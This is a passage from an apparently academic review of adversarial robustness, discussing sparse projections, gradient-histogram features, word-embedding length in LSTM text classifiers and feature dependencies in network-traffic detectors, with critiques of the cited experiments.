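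If a linear classifier with weights u follows a projection W, its weights on the original pixels are Wᵀu, so an input's ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is the absolute score divided by ‖Wᵀu‖₁. A component of length 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 28 if it is spread evenly over 784 pixels and 6.2 if it is spread evenly over 39. This is a good reason to expect sparse components to help against ℓ∞ attacks.

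Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity also reduces ‖Wᵀu‖₂, which would help against ℓ2 attacks. Their definition of the components contradicts this argument because it gives every component, sparse or ordinary, a length of 1. Their bound on ‖Wᵀu‖₂ uses the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This factor is exactly 1 for ordinary components, which are perpendicular, and at least 1 for any other set of components of length 1, so making the components sparse cannot reduce it.

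The experiments fit this distinction fairly well. Under a one-step ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 on MNIST, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary components but stayed above 95% with sparse ones. At 0.2, it was near chance with ordinary components and about 70% with sparse ones. Under ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, accuracy was similar with both kinds of component for small budgets and differed only for larger ones. But for greyscale photographs of airplanes and frogs, sparse components also clearly helped against ℓ2 attacks, which the bound does not explain. All these experiments used a small nonlinear network after the projection, so they do not directly test the formulas for linear classifiers.

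### Histograms of image gradients

Before deep networks became standard, linear classifiers often used hand-designed features. A histogram of oriented gradients, for example, divides an image into small cells and records the strength of each cell's edges in several directions. This summary is coarse, so it might discard small perturbations.

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (January 2026), using CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 64 by 64 pixels. They computed perturbations for VGG16, a deep convolutional network, and applied them to classifiers that used only the histograms, so the attack used no information about those classifiers. These are the results for a linear support vector machine, where random guessing would be 10% accurate.

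| Histogram and budget | Unaltered | One-step attack | Ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cell normalised alone, 4/255 | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| Blocks of 3 by 3 cells, 4/255 | 49.7% | 36.1% | 42.8% |
| Each cell normalised alone, 8/255 | 41.2% | 17.7% | 27.2% |

The one-step attack did more damage to every classifier than the ten-step attack, which is usually the stronger of the two on the attacked network. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the ten-step attack exploits details specific to VGG16 that the histograms do not preserve.

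Gradient features may be fragile because they measure differences between neighbouring pixels, and these differences vary little in photographs but are easy for an attacker to change. Normalisation, which divides the gradients by their local strength, can enlarge the effect of these changes in smooth areas. Larger blocks may have helped because they include more strong edges in the divisor.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Hsain and colleagues used one data set and one attacked network, did not repeat the experiment, and reported accuracy on the images they had trained on. Using training images matters little for the linear classifier, because its accuracy in cross-validation was 41.3%. More seriously, either the reported similarity between original and attacked images is wrong or the attacks were larger than stated. At the larger budget, the cosine similarity averaged 0.83, where 1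 means that the two images are proportional, but changing each value by 8/255 in a photograph of ordinary brightness should leave it above 0.99. The experiment also did not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size, so some of the loss in accuracy may reflect general sensitivity to noise.

### Texts as sequences of word vectors

Neural text classifiers usually replace each word with an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers learned from the contexts where the word appears. The network's input is then dense and has many more numbers than the text has words. If vulnerability grew with the number of numeric inputs, longer embeddings should make a classifier easier to attack.

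Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, trained LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word, on IMDB film reviews and on tweets. They used ten vector lengths from 100 to 1,100. The attack ranked words by how much deleting each one changed the network's confidence, then replaced them with close synonyms, starting with the most important, until the classification changed.

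| Vector length | IMDB, unaltered | IMDB, attacked | Tweets, unaltered | Tweets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 26% | 78.6% | 56.4% |
| 500 | 91% | 27% | 80.8% | 63.0% |
| 1,100 | 93% | 28% | 79.8% | 65.4% |

Longer vectors did not make the networks consistently easier to attack. This makes sense because the attacker edits words and cannot change the numbers in a vector independently, so longer vectors add no new edits. For tweets, the loss of accuracy shrank with every increase in vector length, from 22.2 to 14.4 percentage points. For IMDB film reviews, it showed no clear trend. Attacks reduced accuracy far more on reviews than on tweets, perhaps because reviews have more words to replace.

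The study also shows how much the choice of norm matters. When the length of the IMDB vectors increased from 200 to 1,100, the median ℓ2 distance between original and attacked texts changed little, from 15.9 to 15.1, but the median ℓ1 distance more than doubled, from 178 to 388.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead conclude that an attack works only when the vector lengths match, and they propose combining networks with different lengths as a defence. Attacks on an IMDB network reduced its accuracy to between 22% and 33%, but networks with other vector lengths still scored between 68% and 86% on the same attacked texts. However, they never tested an attack on a second, separately trained network with the same vector length, so separate training could explain the whole effect. Attacks often transfer poorly between separately trained networks, and here they transferred poorly even between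 lengths of 900 and 950.

As a defence, combinations of five networks classified between 68% and 83% of attacked IMDB reviews correctly, but each attack targeted a single network, and an attacker could query the combination instead. The results also do not show how convolutional text classifiers behave under attack. These classifiers slide filters along the sequence of word vectors, so replacing one word affects every filter position that covers it.

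### When features constrain one another

In some kinds of data, dependencies among the features also limit the changes an attacker can make, though correlations among pixels do not. For example, a network packet can carry TCP flags only if it uses TCP, so an attacker who wants to set such a flag may have to change the protocol too.

A dependency of this kind can protect a linear classifier. Suppose a detector gives a weight of −2 to a flag and +3 to TCP, and a malicious connection with a score of 1 does not use TCP. Setting the flag alone would lower the score to −1 and evade the detector, but the attacker must also switch to TCP, which raises the score to 2. Similarly, in the earlier enlarged image, weights of +10 and −10 on two copies of a pixel reduced the ℓ∞ distance from 0.33 to 0.11. If the attacker had to keep the copies equal, these weights would cancel and the distance would return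 to 0.33. Weight in directions in which natural inputs never vary is dangerous only if the attacker can move inputs in those directions.

Sheatsley and colleagues tested whether such constraints protect classifiers. They used two network traffic datasets and learned from them which feature values can occur with each protocol. Their attack changes as few features as possible and checks each change against the learned rules. It still caused misclassification more than 95% of the time, about as often as attacks do in image recognition. When they let the attacker control only five randomly chosen features, about half of the attacks succeeded.

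The dependencies in this traffic therefore ruled out many combinations but still left enough freedom for an attack. However, the learned rules allowed any feature value that had occurred with the same protocol at least once in the training data, without checking whether the other features made the combination implausible. Stricter rules covering several features at once would leave the attacker fewer choices and might protect a classifier better.
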